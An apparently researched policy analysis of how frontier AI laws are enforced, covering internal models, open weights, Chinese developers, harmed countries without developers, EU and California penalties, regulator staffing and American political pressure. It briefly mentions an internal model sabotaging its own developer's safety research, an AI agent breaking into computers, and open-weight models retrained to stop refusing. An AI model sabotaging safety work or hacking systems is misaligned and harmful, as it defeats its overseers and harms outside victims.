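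An earlier case appeared in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave several possible reasons for keeping it internal, including that it may have been specialised for work inside the company or too dangerous to sell. The public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic's voluntary policy requires these reports, and this report described the situation as it stood a month before publication.

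A developer with no products would have the fewest duties. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning for its first product to be a superintelligent system. A company that kept to such a plan would have nothing on the European market. It would also have too little revenue to be required to send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, however much computing power it used.

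Internal models can also harm outsiders, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked the state to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. This requirement would cover conduct like the Hugging Face attack, which did not trigger California's disclosure rules, but not a false police tip or an internal model's sabotage of its own developer's safety research.

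California's government wants to go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the proposals in January.

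Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to voluntarily bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and would report incidents. This could reveal much more than a quarterly summary, but Anthropic could end the arrangement, and it would not apply to any other company.

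### Open weights after they have spread

A developer cannot repair or withdraw a copy of a model that someone has downloaded. That person can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a Brazilian company downloads them, and the European Commission then orders the model off the market. The Commission and other European authorities could still act against several people and companies:

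- **The developer:** The Commission can demand documents, penalise failures that preceded the release, and enforce the Act when the developer offers its next model.
- **Hosting sites:** A site that keeps the weights available after a notice that they are illegal can lose its protection from liability under the EU's Digital Services Act.
- **European businesses:** A company that sells a product built on the model has to obey European rules itself. If it retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power, the Commission's guidelines treat it as a provider.
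- **Criminals:** Police can arrest someone in Europe who uses the model for an attack.

None of these measures affects the copy in Brazil or a private copy on a laptop in Lyon that nobody knows about. The law covers the original release reasonably well, but no amendment passed after the release can solve the practical problem of controlling these copies.

Incident reporting has a similar problem. OpenAI can search its records for signs that a customer used ChatGPT in an attack, but DeepSeek has no records of what people do with copies of its models on their own machines. DeepSeek may learn of an attack from the news or not at all, and if it never learns of the attack, a reporting deadline that starts when the developer finds out will not begin.

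Open weights also protect users from losing a model because of a foreign government's order. When the US government's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, customers worldwide lost access overnight. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight Chinese model that a hospital was running on its own computers.

### Foreign rules and Chinese developers

On paper, foreign laws cover Chinese developers quite well. SB 53, like the AI Act, contains no exception for foreign companies. The National Law Review notes that SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Alibaba's shopping and cloud businesses easily put it over the revenue threshold. It is not publicly known whether Alibaba has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

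Two disputes over DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025 show how much the practical effect can vary. Italy's data-protection authority asked how the company handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it appointed a local representative, suspended new downloads while officials examined its practices, and restored them in April after making changes.

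Both cases concerned privacy, much of which a regulator can check by examining the app, but an inquiry into whether a model could help with a biological weapon would need test results and training records held in China. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Lawyers could dispute whether the EU's AI Office is such a body, but a cautious company would ask the Chinese government before answering the office's questions.

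Companies also differ in how much business they could lose. The European Commission has considerable leverage over Alibaba, which runs the shopping site AliExpress and a cloud business in Europe. It has less over DeepSeek, which gives its weights away and earns little there. American export controls limit which chips both companies can buy, but they set no safety standard and don't let American officials see what the companies build.

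### When a developer stays out of a market

In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to those models, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with the models. Under the AI Act, the provider's duties can fall on the business that brings such a product into Europe, and that business may know very little about how Meta trained the model.

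If a developer never offers a model in Europe, the regulator first loses information, because the AI Office receives no Model Report and has no clear right to test the model. Europeans go without the product but still face many of its risks, since a criminal in another country can use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A delayed release has the same effect until the model arrives, and with hacking tools, defenders may most need to know what attacks to expect during those months.

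Developers' threats to leave a market are often weaker than they sound. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. OpenAI preferred making these changes to staying out of Italy, a much smaller market than the whole EU. A company that withholds one model but still sells others also remains within the regulator's reach for those others.

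Kenya cannot count on the same response because its market is too small. If a developer left, Kenyan businesses would lose a tool their foreign competitors still had.

### Countries that suffer harm but host no developer

If a criminal in Brazil uses an American model to hack a Kenyan hospital, Kenya can prosecute the criminal under its own computer-crime law and ask Brazil for evidence and extradition. The developer is much harder to pursue, because hacking laws usually require proof of intent and the company's staff may not have known about the attack.

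The hospital could sue the developer in Kenya. Kenyan courts have already accepted jurisdiction over Meta, although the company argued that it did not operate in the country, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal let content moderators continue their cases against it. If the hospital won, it would still have to collect the damages, and most of the developer's money is in the United States. California's courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for damages if the proceedings were fair, but the state's statute on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and other penalties. The hospital could therefore collect damages there more easily than a Kenyan regulator could collect a fine.

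The hospital could also sue directly in a California court. After the Bhopal gas leak, India's government sued Union Carbide in New York, and in 1986 the judge sent the case back to India because the plant, the victims and most of the witnesses were there. The company settled for $470 million in 1989. An AI developer would have a harder time making that argument, because the training records and the engineers who designed the safeguards would be in California. The hospital would still have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the break-in. It could not seek a penalty under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can enforce that law.

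Large countries can pressure a company through its local business. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, which had refused to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court also took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite-internet business, to pay fines. X complied and returned in October. Brazil could use similar tactics against an AI developer with customers there, but they would not work against a developer whose only contact with Brazil was an AI agent that broke into a Brazilian computer.

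Governments can also make claims against each other. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's operation. Kenya could argue that the United States has to prevent companies on its territory from causing serious damage abroad. But the Trail tribunal could rule only because both governments had agreed to arbitration, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

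All of these routes begin after the damage, and most require evidence that the developer holds. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ziosi et al. (2026) expected that many governments would want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The American state laws do not provide for such reports to foreign governments. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing one of these laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but copying their transparency rules would not by itself help Kenya's government much. Kenya could require incident reports by law, and a developer with Kenyan customers might comply. After an attack by an internal model, Kenya would have to rely on help from the developer's home country or an apology like the one OpenAI gave Australia.

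## Penalties, staff and political limits on enforcement

A law that clearly covers a developer still has to be enforced. Among the authorities with published rules on frontier AI, only the European Commission can impose a fine large enough to matter to a leading developer. The Commission has about 70 officials for this work, and the US president strongly objects to EU fines on American companies.

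### What happens to a developer that breaks its word

Most of the voluntary arrangements rely on embarrassment to make companies comply. The table compares the formal consequences of noncompliance and shows whether anyone can use each arrangement to stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

| Arrangement | Consequence of a breach | Power to stop training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
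| Seoul commitments | Criticism | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | None known | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI access agreements | Loss of the testers' help and goodwill | None |
| White House Accord | None announced | None |
| EU AI Act | A fine, or removal of the model from the EU market | None stated |
| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None |
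| US export controls | Loss of foreign customers, as in June 2026 | Only over foreign nationals |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | A warning, an order to correct the problem, or suspension of the service | None |

According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), California penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or ignores its own safety framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. New York's original bill would have allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Hochul negotiated them down to a tenth of those amounts.

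The Chinese entry covers only the published rules. The government also has many informal ways to restrain a domestic company, such as private requests from a ministry, which a developer in Beijing would be unwise to ignore.

### Who could halt training or internal use

No authority in the United States or the EU has a power designed to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. The measures in *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, concern the company's duties, the risks of its model and its availability on the market, but do not mention training. Officials could argue that reducing the risk of a model already on sale includes limiting how the company's own staff use it. They would first have to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern, and no court has considered the argument.

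Their position is weaker for a model that has never been on sale, because the Act exempts research and development before release. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending once a company starts using a model internally, but it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. The article on the Act's scope mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover internal use.

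The European Commission can act before a model is released. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before they open a case that could lead to a fine. They must have preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. If OpenAI announced that it would release a dangerous model next week, the Commission could keep it from European customers but could not stop OpenAI from finishing its training.

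The American export-control order of June 2026 came closer to stopping internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis plausible but doubted that a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an export. Export law applies much more clearly to the model's weights. An order limited to the weights would not affect customers, but it would bar foreign researchers from their own company's model, including some who might be needed to fix it.

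Older emergency laws offer little more. In May 2026 Lawfare examined three statutes a president might use to make companies submit models for vetting. It dismissed two and doubted that the third, the Defense Production Act, would be a stable basis. President Biden had used that act to require reports on training. The Institute for Law & AI described the act's powers of compulsion as designed for steel mills and tank factories, and thought the legality of using them would depend on exactly what the government demanded.

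*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill, now in Congress, would go further by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. But *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes such harm, so it would probably not cover a model still in training.

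### How large the fines could be

*Article 101* of the AI Act limits fines for model providers to 3% of annual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer that gives its models away and earns little can therefore be fined up to €15 million.

The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks one of its main duties, misleads officials, refuses them access to a model or ignores an order to reduce a risk. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must then send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

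OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. But an annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year, while the Act uses a company's revenue in its last financial year. The two figures differ widely for companies growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. The table uses OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 and, for Anthropic, four times the quarterly revenue in its securities filing.

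| Basis | Annual revenue | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | $390 million |
| OpenAI, annualised, November 2026 | About $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 × 4 | $5.6 billion | $168 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $68 billion | $2 billion |

A fine on OpenAI decided in December 2026 could therefore be at most about $390 million, roughly a quarter of the maximum implied by the headline revenue. The ceiling will rise sharply in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue.

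A company might risk a fine to avoid delaying a model. Suppose a new model would increase OpenAI's $50 billion revenue by 10%, or $5 billion a year. Each month of delay would then cost over $400 million in sales, so a $1.5 billion fine would equal the sales lost in three to four months. OpenAI would lose less in profit than in sales, because it would also spend less on computers to serve customers. But some customers might move to Anthropic during the delay and never return.

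On the same assumptions, California's maximum penalty is less than the cost of two hours of delay. The state can seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would need 1,500 maximum penalties to reach $1.5 billion.

Removal from the European market could cost a developer much more than a fine. If Europeans accounted for a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, the company would lose $10 billion a year without them.

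### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If OpenAI could gain $1.25 billion in sales by releasing a model three months before its safeguards were ready, a fine of $1.5 billion would deter it only if the chance of paying exceeded 83%.

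The real chance is likely to be far lower, because officials have to notice the violation, prove it and decide to punish it. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the company pays in one case out of eight, and the expected cost falls to about $190 million. This calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation and the lawsuits that an official finding might bring. It also assumes that executives will break the rules whenever they expect to profit. Still, it explains why fines work better against late paperwork, from which a company gains little, than against reckless releases.

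In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how websites responded to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. They tracked more than 27,000 sites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools. When the law took effect in May 2018, sites shared less data with these suppliers and cut their use of them by 15% within a week. By the end of the year, use had returned to its earlier level. One plausible explanation is that companies feared large fines at first and relaxed when few arrived, although the study could not observe their motives.

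Large fines came later and took years to impose. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, ten years after the campaigner Max Schrems first complained about such transfers. The fine was a record at the time but was only about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. Lawfare blamed the slow enforcement partly on a system of 27 national authorities, some short of resources. The AI Act avoids that problem by letting the Commission fine model providers directly.

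The Commission's own fines have also been well below the maximum. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fine was less than 0.3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10%. At the same rate, a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be fined less than $150 million.

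An investigation can change a company's behaviour without a fine. Lawfare argues that online platforms took the EU's Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began to demand information and open cases, although it fined nobody in the first year. The Commission plans to begin gently with AI too. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, with formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. This approach suits a company that wants to comply but is unsure how, but it does much less to deter one that expects to profit from a breach.

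### Staff, money and skills

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most capable models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan. Other official counts put the figure at 38 or slightly over 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the one for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The extra posts depend on that year's EU budget.

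If the evaluation unit divided its 36 people among a dozen developers, each developer would get three. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how companies manage AI risks, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Others want a much larger office. Lawfare cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted in 2025 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

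Britain has put more money into testing. Transformer compared UK AISI's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute that year. UK AISI has since advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has much less money, with up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 financial year, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure every two and a half hours.

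The AI Office now has more powers of access than a unit of its size can easily use. The July 2026 regulation lets it demand a model's weights, entry to the computers that run it and any level of access that employees have. The office can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal how officials test the model. Using these powers requires specialists who understand the company's systems almost as well as its own engineers do, and developers pay such people far more than governments can.

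Hiring outside experts solves only part of the problem, because the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the past year. The rule is sensible, but it will raise doubts about many of the best-qualified testers. The Commission can also question a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

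Developers also know why they tested a model one way rather than another. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies do not have to disclose important judgements, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that companies would use to report these choices, without requiring them to make particular ones. This would take few resources and help a small office decide what to ask. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the developers, which would reveal more but require far more people.

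### American pressure and European dependence

Trump responded to the Google fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price". The United States had already retaliated over a smaller case, the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on Elon Musk's social network X in December 2025. The State Department imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms. The US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target, so a fine on OpenAI could hurt Mistral, its main European competitor.

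Europe also relies on the companies it would punish. Its businesses and governments run much of their software on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop or sell frontier models. In a May 2026 debate, the main groups in the European Parliament warned about dependence on foreign models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European companies with products built on it would have to replace it. Security teams might lose one of their better tools for finding software flaws while attackers elsewhere kept using the model.

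These costs seem to have made the Commission cautious. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found in September that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strongly. Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

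But the Commission has not given in to American pressure. It fined Google despite earlier American threats, and it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November. Four months without an AI Act fine is too short a period to draw conclusions from, since the case against X took two years. American pressure may affect the size and timing of penalties more than whether the Commission imposes them, and outsiders will find that hard to detect. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement, a period that ends in early February 2027, to shape later enforcement for years.

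American officials face fewer political obstacles but are also bound by fewer rules. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, as The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported. After what happened to Anthropic in June, that threat probably worries developers more than California's $1 million penalty. But it gives them a reason to please officials, which may have nothing to do with keeping a published safety promise.

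### Courts, insurers, investors and buyers

People with their own reasons to hold a developer to its promises could do some of the enforcement. A victim who sues a developer for negligence can use the developer's published safety framework as evidence of the precautions it considered necessary. American courts can also make a company hand over internal documents, which few regulators of frontier AI can do. California's case against OpenAI may show how well this works, though a judgment could take years.

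European victims will have a stronger claim from 9 December 2026, when new EU product liability rules begin to treat software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The rules cover only individuals, so a patient hurt in a cyberattack on a hospital might have a claim, but the hospital would not. Some members of the European Parliament want to fill such gaps by adding liability provisions to the AI Act.

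Employees could expose violations much earlier, but they take a large personal risk by doing so. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that whistleblowers can sue to enforce their protections under SB 53 but can win only a court order and their legal fees. An engineer who lost a well-paid job would have to seek compensation under another law.

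Insurers have a direct interest in preventing accidents. They already ask businesses about computer security before selling them cyber insurance, and they helped discipline American nuclear plants. But they set prices using records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If insurers will not cover a risk, they have little reason to inspect the company that creates it. A law requiring developers to carry insurance could change that, if any insurer were willing to sell it.

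Investors will gain legal power if OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with plans to list on the stock market. Shareholders can sue over a false statement that affected the share price, which gives a listed company good reason to describe its safety practices accurately. But the risk of such a lawsuit does not require those practices to be strict. A company can protect itself by warning investors that it may loosen its policies, and shareholders who want faster growth may prefer that it does.

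Large customers have the most immediate influence. A bank or health ministry could write a developer's safety promises into its contract, demand prompt notice of incidents and reserve the right to end the contract if the developer breaks them. Kenya's government could do this without new international law, although it would get better terms by negotiating together with other countries.

Buyers sometimes want less caution, and a government can use its power as a customer to punish a developer for keeping its restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from defence business by labelling it a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting the decision in court in June.
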